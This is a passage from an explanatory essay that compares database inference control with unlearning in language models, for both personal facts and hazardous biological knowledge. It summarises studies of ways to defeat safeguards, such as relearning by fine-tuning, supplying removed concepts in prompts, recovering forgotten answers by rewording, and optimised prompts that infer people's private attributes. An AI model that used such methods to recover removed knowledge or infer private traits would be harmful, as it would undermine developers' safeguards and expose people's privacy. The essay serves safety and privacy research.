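At each stage, the system has a collection of sets of cells and must hide at least one cell from each set. Finding the smallest selection is NP-hard, so the program repeatedly hides the cell that appears in the most remaining sets. In Cole's case it would start with her rank. (If every inference needed only one fact, the cheapest selection would be a minimum cut, which is easy to compute and which researchers have also applied to unlearning in language models.)

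The researchers tested this on a synthetic table of 10,000 tax records with 14 columns, hiding between 10 and 100 sensitive cells. The number of extra cells hidden grew roughly in proportion to the number of sensitive ones. Compared with the greedy method, choosing cells at random from the sets hid about 5.3 times as many cells in total, and a method that ignored whether a rule currently revealed anything hid about 1.4 times as many.

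Relaxing the standard did surprisingly little to reduce the number of hidden cells. The system hid only about 15% fewer cells when it allowed users to rule out as many as 90% of a cell's possible values, and almost no fewer when it allowed them to rule out half. This is probably because many of the rules, such as the one from postcode to state, reveal either everything or nothing about a cell. If so, a data holder with rules like these gains little from tolerating partial compromise.

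### Deleting a value and its support

Privacy laws in many places let people demand that a company erase their data. If related data remain, the company or its users may still be able to infer the erased value. *Meaningful Data Erasure in the Presence of Dependencies* (Chakraborty, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2025) defines a deletion as successful if, afterward, the dependencies in the database support no inference about the value that they didn't already support when someone first entered it.

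The order in which data are entered therefore matters. Suppose a database has a rule that anyone in the city of Irvine has area code 714 or 949. Alice enters her area code, 949, and later her city, Irvine. If she then deletes only the area code, users can still infer from her city that it was 714 or 949, which nobody could have inferred when she entered it. The system must delete the city as well. But if she entered her city first, the system can keep it, because users could already narrow her area code to those two before she entered it.

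Finding the smallest set of extra deletions is again NP-hard. The researchers compared three programs. The first uses integer linear programming, in which each value is either deleted or kept, and always finds the smallest set. The second traces the dependencies as a network and also finds the smallest set if they contain no cycles. The third is a greedy program that runs faster but makes each choice without accounting for dependencies further down the chain. The table shows the average number of extra values that the two exact programs deleted for each value erased. It also shows the results for a method that ignores when the data arrived and deletes at least one value for every dependency.

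| Data | Extra deletions | Extra deletions if order of arrival is ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter posts | 0.29 | 321.1 |
| Synthetic tax records | 4.07 | 4.07 |
| Campus sensors | 5.43 | 1,021.8 |
| Conference submissions | 3.78 | 74.5 |
| Simulated sales records | 17.63 | 722.2 |

The greedy program did just as well except on the tax records, where it deleted 4.2 extra values on average. These deletion counts look low, but the large reductions come from the definition of success, not from clever programming. Taking account of order doesn't reduce deletions on the tax records, where all of a person's data arrive at once.

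The definition also allows a deleted value to remain inferable if it could already be inferred before it was entered, which a person asking for erasure might not expect. Suppose a firm enters Cole's rank and the pay scale on Monday and her salary on Tuesday. When it deletes the salary, it can keep the rank and pay scale, since they already implied the salary on Monday. Anyone with access to them can still work out that she earns 45. The deletion has undone the effect of Tuesday's entry, but it hasn't made her salary secret. Differential privacy makes a similar comparison, between a release with one person's record and a release without it. Undoing an entry's effect may be a fair reading of a right to erase one's data, but full deniability is the more suitable standard for a data holder who wants to stop people from learning the value.

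### Dependencies missing from the list

All these methods start with a list of dependencies, and their guarantees cover only those dependencies. Chakraborty and colleagues argue that companies can often find the dependencies in their own business rules or learn them from the data, and that the law requires only reasonable measures. This is persuasive as a standard for compliance, but if the list is incomplete, the minimum-cost solution can leave data exposed. If Cole's employer had overlooked the list of salaries by start date, it would have withheld only ranks, at a cost of 4. That would have blocked the two derivations it knew about, but her salary could still have been derived using the overlooked list. Closing the whole personnel file would have protected her salary, but would have withheld more than necessary.

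Pappachan and colleagues tested how much a list can miss. They gave their protected tax table to HoloClean, a program that repairs databases by learning patterns from the surviving data, and asked it to fill in people's hidden states. HoloClean recovered all of them when only the sensitive cells were hidden, but at most 14 of 90 when the supporting cells were hidden too. Guesses based on how common each state was in the visible data recovered between 3% and 10%, so the unlisted patterns seem to have added fairly little. This is encouraging, but the table was synthetic and the researchers chose ten rules that held without exception. They left out rules that are only usually true, because including them would make almost everything in a database depend on everything else.

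Several weak dependencies can together reveal a great deal. *Inference-Aware & Privacy-Preserving Deletion in Databases* (2026) points out that a system that treats each dependency as all or nothing must either delete too much or ignore weak ones that combine into a serious leak. Suppose a reader gives Mr X a 50% chance of having a certain diagnosis, and five open facts about him are each twice as likely if he has it. If the facts are otherwise unrelated, any one of them raises the chance to 67%, but all five raise it to 97%. To keep it below 75%, a data holder would have to withhold four of the five.

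Statistical offices have a more complete list than most, since they know which totals they have published. Even so, *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW* (2025) describes two gaps in how the US Bureau of Labor Statistics protects its employment and wage figures. Suppression protects only against readers who add, subtract and multiply by constants. The Bureau also can't predict what a new kind of table would expose when combined with existing ones, so it holds back statistics it could otherwise produce from the same data.

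Readers of the disease table can learn more about a withheld count if they know that the office withholds counts below 10. Suppose it withholds the 5, 20, 30 and 40. The totals show that both withheld counts in district B are at least 20, so the count below 10 must be in district A. Either disease Y has fewer than 10 patients there, or disease X does, in which case Y has more than 15. The totals alone allow Y any value from 0 to 25, but the rule leaves only 0 to 9 and 16 to 25. If the office also marks which count it withheld first, only 0 to 9 remains. Full deniability has a similar weakness, because it assumes that users don't know which cells are sensitive.

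Users can also create dependencies that the data holder can't list. *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (2020) considers a company that gives each user a pseudonym calculated from their identity with a secret key. If a user passes her pseudonym to a friend, who saves it in disguised form in his own account, the company can't recognise it as data about her. The paper's definition of deletion therefore applies only if the user also asks the company to delete everything else in its records that the deleted data influenced.

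Even a complete list of what to withhold goes out of date, because new data can create a derivation or break one. If the firm corrects its records to show that a colleague with a different salary started on the same day as Cole, her start date no longer identifies her salary, and the firm could release start dates again. But anyone who copied the salary list before the correction could still use it.

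## What the precedents imply for unlearning personal facts

Suppose a language model has learned Cole's rank, the pay scale and her salary, and she asks the developer to remove the salary. The database research suggests that removing the salary alone will not be enough, because the model could still infer it from her rank and the pay scale.

1. The facts the model keeps imply the one it has lost.
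2. The model, or someone using it, can draw the inference.
3. The aim is that nobody can get the fact from the model, which is more than the model failing to recall it.

If all three premises are true, removing the target alone fails. The reasoning is sound, but each premise holds only for some facts or some aims. For example, a randomly assigned passport number usually can't be inferred from the rest of the training text, so the first premise is false and removing the number may well be enough.

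### Deducing a family relationship

Family relationships are a natural test of the first premise because so many of them follow from others. In an example from Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, a model has learned that Camila Flores's husband is Xavier Ross, that Wyatt Ross's father is Xavier Ross, and that Camila's child is Wyatt. If the developer removes only the last fact, anyone can get it back by applying the rule that a husband's child is also his wife's child. (The rule would be wrong about a stepchild, but the researchers treat it as always true.)

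Their definition makes this precise. Let K be the facts the model held before unlearning, U the facts it lost, and R a list of rules. Ω(K − U, R) is the set of all remaining facts together with everything that follows from them by the rules, however many steps it takes. Unlearning a target fact k is

- deep if k is not in Ω(K − U, R)
- superficial if the model has lost k itself but k is still in Ω(K − U, R)

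In the example, the developer can unlearn the target deeply by removing it along with either of the other two facts. Each of these pairs is a minimal deep unlearning set, because putting back either fact in the pair would make the target available again. Wu and colleagues score a method by its recall, the share of a minimal set that the model has lost, and they use whichever minimal set gives the highest figure. Removing only the target gives a recall of 1/2. Any recall below 1 means someone can still deduce the target, because the model has not lost a complete minimal set. The researchers also measure accuracy, the share of facts outside the minimal set that the model keeps.

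One study invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, such as jobs and birthplaces, and used 48 rules for deducing relationships. It trained four models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on the facts, then tested four unlearning methods on 55 relationships, one at a time. No method reached 0.8 on both average recall and average accuracy for any model. The best result was an average recall of 0.75 on a 7-billion-parameter model, with accuracy kept at 0.8 or above. It came from gradient ascent, which trains the model to make larger errors on the target. A method could therefore make the model lose up to a fifth of its other facts and still leave many targets open to deduction.

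Gradient ascent could remove the target alone with little damage. Deep unlearning is harder because a single target can require removing more than ten facts. Most of the damage was to facts close to the target. When gradient ascent reached a recall of 0.8 on the two largest models, it preserved more than 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family relationships.

These results show that target-only removal fails when the first premise is true, but the researchers designed the data to make it true. They had considered using real facts but found only a few scattered cases in which one fact followed from others. They attributed this to gaps in the available collections of facts and the difficulty of checking what a model has learned. Their explanation may be right, but it doesn't establish how often a real person's secret follows from other facts.

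### Inferences that are only probable

One real-world fact often makes another more likely without proving it. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, therefore measured how strongly the remaining facts suggest the target, the fact to be unlearned. They took 200 targets for each of two models from a collection of more than a million facts based largely on Wikipedia. After unlearning, they asked each model about facts that could connect the target's two entities in up to three steps, and kept those it affirmed with enough confidence. Another language model then rated from 0 to 5 how confidently someone could infer the target from those facts alone. On a sample of 50 targets, its ratings correlated strongly with those of three PhD students.

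The unlearning score is the proportional fall in this rating, so a fall from 5 to 2 scores 0.6. In most cases, including the supporting facts made the score at least 20% lower than when the judge considered only the model's confidence in the target. For example, negative preference optimization (NPO), which makes the unwanted answers less likely than they were in the original model, scored 0.389 in one test with the target alone and 0.244 with the supporting facts included.

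Some of the largest percentage falls mean little because the unlearning had barely worked. In one case the score fell by about half, but only from 0.157 to 0.076. By contrast, the NegGrad+ method scored 0.956 without the supporting facts and 0.904 with them, but it blocked the inferences by damaging most of what the model knew around the target. The model then gave its original answer to only 17.5% of questions about nearby facts.

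One of the target facts was that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. After unlearning, the model no longer gave this fact with high confidence, but its answers still confirmed that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owns Brookfield Place. To infer the target from these two facts, a reader would have to assume that the firm's connection with the company included this building. This makes it an abductive channel rather than a deductive one, in the terms Garvey and colleagues used for military databases. If the first premise covers such cases, the argument supports only the weaker conclusion that the target, once removed, is easier to guess than a direct question would suggest.

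### Removing the supporting facts as well

Statistical offices deal with this problem by complementary suppression. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) tried the equivalent for language models in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*. Their method, DUMIC, has three stages.

1. It asks the model about the target's subject, then about the people and things in the answer, looking for chains of facts that lead to the other end of the target. It also reads names from the model's internal activity that do not appear in the answer.
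2. A language model discards chains that don't support the target.
3. DUMIC finds the cheapest set of facts that breaks every remaining chain, counting the model's confidence in a fact as the cost of removing it. This is a minimum cut.

Suppose we want a model to forget that Ron and Ginny Weasley, two characters in the Harry Potter novels, are siblings. One chain of facts implies this through their father, Arthur, and another through their mother, Molly. Suppose also that the model's confidence, in invented figures, is 0.95 that Arthur is Ron's father, 0.80 that he is Ginny's, 0.90 that Molly is Ron's mother and 0.85 that she is Ginny's. Deleting the two facts about Ginny's parents breaks both chains and removes the least total confidence, 0.80 + 0.85 = 1.65, while leaving the facts about Ron's parents in the model.

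The researchers tested this on two models, Gemma4-31B and Qwen3.5-27B, using for each the 100 facts from the novels that had the most supporting chains. On Gemma, the minimum cut increased the number of facts to remove from 100 to 232, and removing every supporting fact the search found increased it to 639. The table gives the results for NPO-GDR, a version of NPO that also trains the model on facts it should keep. "Nearby facts" is the share of questions about neighbouring facts that the model answered as it had before.

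| Facts removed | Gemma, unlearning score | Gemma, nearby facts | Qwen, unlearning score | Qwen, nearby facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.387 | 0.926 | 0.555 | 0.948 |
| Targets and minimum cut | 0.583 | 0.844 | 0.883 | 0.891 |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.999 | 0.196 | 0.947 | 0.613 |

On Qwen, the minimum cut provides most of the benefit of removing everything and does much less damage. On Gemma, the cut leaves the score well short of 1, but removing everything ruins the model's knowledge of the novels.

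The unlearning score for a chain of facts is the proportional drop in the model's lowest confidence in any fact in the chain. If the model's confidence in two linked facts was 0.9 and 0.8 before unlearning and is 0.9 and 0.6 afterwards, the chain scores 1 − 0.6/0.8 = 0.25. If the model now gets either fact wrong or answers "unknown", the chain scores 1. The final score is an average over chains and targets.

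The score therefore measures how much the model's confidence in the supporting facts has fallen. The researchers didn't ask the unlearned models to work out whether Ron and Ginny are siblings, and the score doesn't include the model's recall of the target. This favours methods that train directly on the supporting facts, while removing only the targets can raise the score only through side effects. A broken model can also get a perfect score. When the researchers used plain gradient ascent to remove all the supporting facts from Gemma, it scored 1.000 for unlearning and zero for both nearby facts and reasoning.

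The comparison is fairer because the chains used for scoring came from a separate map of the novels, so they could include ones that DUMIC's search had missed. The researchers also checked whether the cut worked only because it gave the model more examples to unlearn. When they enlarged the target-only set on Qwen to 236 examples, the same number as in the cut, its NPO-GDR score rose from 0.555 to 0.716, compared with 0.883 for the cut. This removed about half of the cut's advantage, and the rest seems to come from choosing the right facts.

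The benefit also shrank as the number of targets grew. On Qwen, the cut's average score across five unlearning methods was 0.991 for 50 targets, 0.915 for 100 and 0.729 for 200. Wang and colleagues suggest that the search found fewer of the supporting chains for the added targets. Each larger set included facts with fewer known chains, so the number of targets may not be the only cause of the fall. Still, it is a bad sign for a developer who may receive requests from thousands of people.

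DUMIC would also miss some inferences however long it searched, because it looks only for chains that run from one end of the target to the other. Dalton's salary followed from a total, two averages and a colleague's pay, which don't form such a chain.

### Rederived, or never erased?

The second premise is easy to accept for a human user, who can get the two facts about Xavier from a model and work out that Wyatt is Camila's child. It is harder to show that a model will rederive a fact it has lost, because the fact may still be there. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) found that unlearning often worked by disrupting a model's focus on keywords in the question, and that emphasising those words in the prompt was enough to recover the answer.

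Choi, Park and colleagues (2024) encountered the same ambiguity using a different approach in *Breaking Chains*. They removed single facts, such as who runs Tesla, and then asked questions that depend on them, such as where Tesla's chief executive was born. The table shows how often two models ranked the correct answer first, before and after NPO with extra training on facts to keep.

| Model | Removed facts, before | Removed facts, after | Questions that depend on them, before | Questions that depend on them, after |
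|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.2% | 66.8% | 98.1% | 90.0% |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | 89.1% | 36.6% | 81.4% | 88.5% |

Neither model lost much ability to answer the dependent questions, and Phi improved. But Llama could still identify two-thirds of the facts it was supposed to have lost, so it may have used them to answer many of those questions. A model may also have learned the final answer directly from a sentence that mentions Tesla's chief executive and his birthplace together. The results show that a test of isolated facts misses much of what a model can still answer, but they don't show that the models reasoned their way to answers without the removed facts.

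*What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) found that, before unlearning, models recalled facts more often when those facts were more entangled with their other knowledge, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. After one of the two unlearning methods in the study, the relationship reversed, and models recalled the more entangled facts less often. This complicates the idea that connections between facts help models recover what they have lost, since well-connected facts should then leak most.

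A cleaner experiment would use invented people, as Wu and colleagues did, and add a second model trained on the supporting facts but not the target. If the unlearned model produces the target more often than the second model, some of the original fact has survived. Otherwise, the removal worked, and any remaining correct answers come from inference or luck. The same comparison, with and without a person's record, distinguishes a leak of that record from a prediction based on other data.

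### Inferring traits from ordinary text

There is better evidence that models can infer personal facts they have never been told. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) credits Staab and colleagues (2023) with the first study of such inferences by language models. They showed that models could work out traits such as age, location and occupation from indirect clues in people's writing. According to the survey, they also found that anonymising the text first, or training the model to behave more safely, gave only limited protection. Later work on photographs found that generally more capable models were also better at this kind of inference.

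Suppose someone complains online that the vaporetto was late again on her way to work, and mentions elsewhere that she will retire in four years. A vaporetto is a Venetian water bus, so she probably works in or near Venice and is around 60, though she stated neither fact. A person could infer this too, but a model can do it for thousands of strangers at very little cost.

*Stop Tracking Me!* (2026) sets out the general form of the attack. The attacker starts with a text by each person in a group, puts each text into a prompt, and has the model guess a list of attributes, such as age and location. The attacker then rewords the prompt to maximize the number of correct guesses across all the people and attributes. The model's parameters don't change, and the attack doesn't require the writers to have been in the training data. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026) used a strong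 version of the attack to test methods for disguising text. Its prompt told the model to consider style and context as well as content, and to rate its certainty from 1 to 5. The paper notes that modern models can combine weak signals scattered through a text.

A question to a chatbot can reveal something about the person who asks it. In an experiment in *Improving User Privacy in Personalized Generation* (2026), a language model identified the relevant attribute every time when it saw the user's full profile, and 55% of the time when it saw only the user's query. The 55% needs to be compared with the accuracy of guesses made without seeing the query, because a successful attack may get most of its accuracy from common values and general correlations, as Jayaraman and Evans found with hospital records.

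This evidence makes the second premise stronger than it was for databases. A payroll system supplied facts and the reader did the reasoning, but a language model can do both. The evidence also shows a kind of inference that unlearning can't prevent. In the Venice example, the attacker provides all the personal information, and the model adds only general knowledge about water buses and retirement. Deleting the writer from the training data wouldn't stop the inference, and no developer would remove a model's knowledge of water buses to protect her. A developer could instead train the model to decline such requests, or the writer could remove the clues before posting.

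### How a model differs from a database

Unlike a statistical office with its list of published totals, a developer has to discover a model's facts by questioning it, and the answers are incomplete. When DUMIC searched Gemma using only the names in Gemma's answers, it found 828 valid chains, covering 76 of the 100 targets. Reading names from the model's internal activity raised these counts to 1,376 chains and 93 targets. The separate map of the novels contained 2,794 chains that Gemma could support, with at least one for every target. A developer removing facts about a private person would have no such map to check against.

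A model also holds facts with varying confidence, while a published total is simply available, so it is unclear when a chain is broken. Suppose a chain has three facts and the model is right about each with probability 0.8. DUMIC uses the lowest confidence in the chain, which here is 0.8. But if the errors are independent, all three answers will be right only 0.8³, or 51%, of the time. The measured success of unlearning also depends on the cut-off for counting a fact as retained. Wei and colleagues counted a fact even if the model gave it a probability of only about 50%. When they required more confidence, fewer supporting facts counted and the unlearning looked more effective, although the model was the same.

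Databases and models also differ in how wording affects deletion. Deleting a database cell removes that copy of the value, however a user phrases the query. A model may respond differently to "Ginny's brother is Ron" and "Who are Ron's siblings?", and unlearning one wording may not affect the other. Wei and colleagues tested their models with multiple-choice questions. On one model, NPO scored 0.181 for direct removal after they had presented the unwanted facts as sentences, and 0.690 after they had presented them as multiple-choice questions like those in the test. Some of the apparent success may therefore come from the model learning to avoid one form of question. This weakens the analogy with databases but strengthens the case against removing only the target, because a developer has to remove the target in every wording before the supporting facts become the main problem.

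Database researchers never solved the problem of outside knowledge, and it is at least as serious for language models. In the Weasley example, DUMIC's minimum cut removes the facts about Ginny's parents and keeps those about Ron's. A user who tells the model that Arthur and Molly are Ginny's parents restores both chains of inference. To guard against users who know either half, the developer would have to remove the facts about Ron's parents as well, just as a statistical office must suppress extra counts to guard against a reader who knows one of the withheld ones. A model connected to a search engine can look up the missing half itself.

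All four differences make deep unlearning harder to carry out or verify. None of them is a reason to think that removing the target alone would be enough.

### What erasure is supposed to achieve

Whether rederivation counts as a failure depends on the third premise. Choi and colleagues state the usual goal of unlearning, which is for the model to behave as if the developer had never trained it on the removed data. If D is the training data, F is the part to forget and ≈ means "behaves like", the goal is

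Unlearn(Train(D), F) ≈ Train(D − F)

A model trained without the sentence that gives Cole's salary could still learn her rank and the pay scale, and infer from them that she earns 45. By this standard, an unlearned model that makes the same inference has met the goal. Chakraborty and colleagues' definition of erasure in databases also allows inferences that were possible before someone entered the value. For a developer with this aim, the third premise is false, so the argument from precedent doesn't apply.

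If the aim is to stop anyone from getting the fact from the model, the argument applies in full, and even retraining from scratch could fail, because it leaves out only the documents on the list. Deep unlearning also removes facts that imply the target, so it may affect people who didn't ask for it. To hide that Wyatt is Camila's child, a developer must also remove either the fact that Camila is married to Xavier or the fact that Xavier is Wyatt's father, and Xavier might reasonably object to either removal.

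European regulators have begun to discuss inference by AI models, mostly when deciding whether data count as personal. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, issued an opinion in 2024 after the Irish authority asked when an AI model counts as anonymous. According to Mondaq's *Unwrapping the EDPB's Guidance on AI Models and Data Protection*, the board recommended deciding case by case, focusing on whether anyone could extract or infer personal data from the model.

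In July, the EDPB adopted its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), under which data can safely count as anonymous if nobody can isolate a person's record, link it to other data or infer things about the person. Lawyers have summarised the inference test in different ways. In Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), the test is whether someone could deduce information accurately enough to identify a person or single them out. In McCann FitzGerald's *New EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation*, it is whether any specific and meaningful inference about the person is possible. Data that allowed an accurate guess at a known person's salary would clearly fail McCann FitzGerald's version, but under Sidley's the guess might matter only if it helped to pick her out.

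A failed test leaves the question open, because the EDPB then calls for further analysis. The law requires protection only against the means that a relevant person is reasonably likely to use. Protection against every conceivable reader is impossible, as Dwork and Naor showed. In one case the draft cites, the EU's highest court had to consider a press release from the point of view of investigative journalists, because the release was meant for the press and such journalists are better than most people at finding things out. The legal standard is more workable, but someone still has to decide what such a reader would know.

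A second draft, the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), addresses language models more directly. It warns that a model could infer additional information about people from training data about them and others, and that its ability to reason may add to the risk. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), a legal commentary, reads the draft as conceding that developers can't yet easily remove what a model has learned. The EDPB is accepting comments on the draft until 30 October 2026.

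These documents do not imply a duty of deep unlearning. The anonymisation draft expressly gives no guidance on interpreting laws that may require the erasure of original data. A regulator can recognise inference as a risk without holding that a request to erase one fact also covers every fact that implies it. Such a duty would be very hard to meet and would often conflict with the interests of other people in the data.

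A developer who receives Cole's request can reasonably try to undo the effect of every document that states her salary. Promising that nobody will be able to work out her salary is a much larger commitment, because it would mean removing either her rank or the pay scale. If the developer removed only the pay scale, a colleague with a copy could still work out her salary by asking the model for her rank.

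## What the precedents imply for removing hazardous knowledge

Most hazardous knowledge is general truth about the world, unlike Cole's salary, which her employer chose and could change. If a developer wants a model to be useless for making a biological weapon, it has to remove facts that a competent laboratory could establish again and that nobody can change after a leak. The target is also usually an ability rather than a single value. Someone either knows that Cole earns 45 or doesn't, but people can be better or worse at planning an experiment. Most of the supporting facts are ordinary biology and chemistry that students and doctors need, and libraries already hold part of the rest.

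### Which database assumptions survive

Most of the database methods assume that the data holder knows what the secret is, knows which facts imply it and controls the release.

The first assumption holds only roughly. A developer can name a topic, but must also define a boundary that a program can apply to hundreds of millions of documents. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe an attempt at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to find text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Of the six kinds of classifier they tried, a large model given written instructions did best on artificial test documents. But when they used it to double-check a smaller classifier trained on labelled examples, a model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on harmful questions than one trained without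 filtering. They suspect that real documents differ from the artificial ones, and that harm is too subtle to define in a simple instruction.

Unlike a payroll office, which knows exactly which column it is hiding, a language model's developer may not know exactly what to remove, because the people who know the secret sometimes can't share it. Anthropic worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration on a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons, but the agency had to keep some of the relevant information classified. The company therefore wrote hundreds of artificial prompts, ran them through the classifier and let the agency check the results.

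The second assumption fails almost completely, because nobody has a list of the dependencies in biology comparable to the ten rules that Pappachan and colleagues used for tax records. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, point out that some training text improves an unwanted ability without containing any of the unwanted knowledge.

A language model developer has some of the control over release found in the precedents. It chooses its training text and, if it runs the model on its own servers, can check requests and answers. It doesn't control textbooks, journals or other companies' models. If it publishes the model's parameters, it also loses control of the model because it can't recall the copies.

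### Supplying the missing concept

A user can put outside knowledge directly into a prompt. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that this defeats even perfect removal, and they illustrate the point with a toy model of animals. The model has six basic concepts: ear, eye, tail, big, striped and gallops. It also has three rules:

- Anything with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat.
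- A big, striped cat is a tiger.
- A big, striped animal that gallops is a zebra.

Suppose the developer removes the concept of a tiger completely. The model keeps all six basic concepts because it needs them for cats and zebras. A user can still describe a big, striped cat, give it any name and ask questions about it.

The developer could try to protect the secret by removing a supporting concept too, but removing any of them would damage the model's other knowledge. Without the concepts of ears, eyes or tails, the model can't recognise cats, and without "big" or "striped" it can't recognise zebras. The user could also put back whichever concept the developer removed.

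If M is the original model, M′ is the model after removal and x is a question about the removed topic, the claim is that for some prompt

M(x) ≈ M′(prompt + x)

Retraining from scratch wouldn't help, because a model that has never encountered tigers can still learn about them from a prompt, and no unlearning method can remove more knowledge than leaving it out of training does. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter requests and answers. They add that filtering has limits too, since a user can split a forbidden task into harmless-looking questions, and a refusal may hint at what is worth pursuing.

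The argument is sound as a claim about what is possible, and database researchers would have recognised it as the problem of outside knowledge. But the paper reports no experiments, and its example makes restoring removed knowledge look easy, because the definition of a tiger fits on one line and anyone who can write it already knows what a tiger is. An ability that depends on hundreds of pages of specialist literature is harder to restore, because the user has to find the right pages and the model has to apply them correctly.

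### Clues scattered through the training text

A model may also recover a missing fact without help from the user if its training text contains enough clues. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, a 2019 language model, learned basic French from short French phrases in English documents.

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of inference in *Connecting the Dots*. They gave GPT-3.5 further training on the distances between well-known cities and a place called "City 50337". Each distance puts the unnamed place on a circle around a known city, so three distances are usually enough to locate it. Together, the training examples imply that City 50337 is Paris, although none of them identifies it. The researchers used five hidden cities, with about 5,000 training examples for each, and left out known cities within 2,000 kilometres so that the answer wouldn't be obvious.

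When asked to name the hidden cities, the trained models were right 56% of the time on average, with no distances in the prompts and no written reasoning. In another task, models learned hidden yes/no values from statements about whether sums of those values were odd or even, and gave the correct values an average probability of 80%. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both.

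An auditor for a statistical database would refuse to release three exact distances from known points to a secret location, because together they reveal it. A developer who deletes only the sentences that name the location leaves those distances in the training data, and a model could still infer the location from them. A statistical office makes the same mistake when it withholds one count but publishes the total and the other counts, since anyone can recover the missing count by subtraction.

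The results were unreliable, though, even in these simple settings. Models could often state a rule such as "add 14" after seeing examples of it, but they struggled with slightly more complicated formulas. The researchers also built each data set around the fact they wanted the model to infer. They thought the models of the time were unlikely to make the much more complex inferences that would matter for safety. That was a reasonable judgement about GPT-4, but it offers little reassurance about far more capable models in 2026.

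Later work has extended the finding. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models can use facts from earlier training to make inferences about new examples, and cites evidence that they can describe behaviour they learned only from demonstrations. However, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a review published in August 2026, still treats it as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data that passes a practical filter.

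*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on the other side. These models learn from sequences of amino acids much as chatbots learn from text. The researchers removed various groups of viral proteins from the training data. In a model with 650 million parameters, removing some virus families mainly reduced performance on those families, and the remaining families did little to make up for the loss. On a different task, further training on permitted proteins recovered part of what a larger model had lost. Permitted data can therefore support some of a removed ability, but in this field it was a poor substitute for the missing data. A protein model doesn't reason in words, so the result may not apply to a chatbot that does.

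### Building a model that never learned

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence that removal can work. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). They trained some on unfiltered text and others on text from which they had removed biology relevant to weapons.

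The filter first searches each document for technical terms from a list. About 92% of the documents in the main training set contained too few of these terms to need further checks. A strict version of the filter discards the rest. A more selective version sends flagged documents from the final stage of training to a classifier and keeps those classified as harmless. This reduced the share removed from the final-stage data from 9.4% to 5.0%. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training.

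To measure what the models knew, the researchers used public multiple-choice questions that are related to biological weapons but harmless in themselves. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of these questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second test in which the model never sees the options together, and the score depends on which answer it assigns the highest probability.

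On the first test, the filtered models scored below the unfiltered model but above models treated with circuit breaking, a method applied after training that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text. On the second test, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not noticeably lower scores on tests of unrelated knowledge, common sense and reading.

The methods differed more when the researchers tried to put the knowledge back. They trained the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps, and filtering held up better than the alternatives. Earlier safeguards usually failed within a few hundred steps. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles was enough to undo circuit breaking quickly, but it did not weaken the effect of filtering. This matters for published models because people often train them further for innocent purposes.

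305 million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of the original training text. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands.

They also tested Shumailov and colleagues' prediction. They gave the models 1,000 new questions, each with a scientific paper's summary, which contained the answer. The filtered models did well, so filtering did not stop them from using hazardous information in a prompt. Adding circuit breaking to the filtering largely prevented this, but no defence withstood retraining and supplied text together.

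This confirms the prediction only for an easy task, because the researchers designed the questions so that a non-expert could answer them from the summary. The experiment doesn't show whether a filtered model could combine many papers into a workable plan, or notice that one of them was wrong. O'Brien and colleagues also argue that a model adds little if a search tool can find the information, because a person could use the tool without the model. That is true of looking up a fact, but a novice might gain more from a model that can explain what it finds.

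Filtering also seems to suit technical knowledge better than bad behaviour in general. Other researchers have found that removing toxic text doesn't reliably make a model harder to provoke into toxic replies. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, while a tendency to be rude or to comply with harmful requests needs no specialist facts.

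### Later tests of filtering

Other groups have confirmed that filtering can be selective, but they disagree about how much it achieves. Chen and colleagues used it to reduce a model's accuracy on weapons-related questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on other tests. Random guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's margin over chance. The reduction was modest because the unfiltered model's score was not far above chance. Chen and colleagues did not test whether retraining would restore the knowledge.

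Rathi and Radford used medicine as a safe substitute for a dangerous subject. They removed individual tokens about medicine from the training data and kept the surrounding text. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. Deleting whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to cutting compute by a factor of about 30. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, and the effect of filtering increased with model size.

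A model can still learn to recognise medical questions when medical tokens have been removed from its training. After training to refuse such questions, the filtered model refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. However, it was less able to tell one branch of medicine from another, so a developer might struggle to set different rules for different parts of a removed subject.

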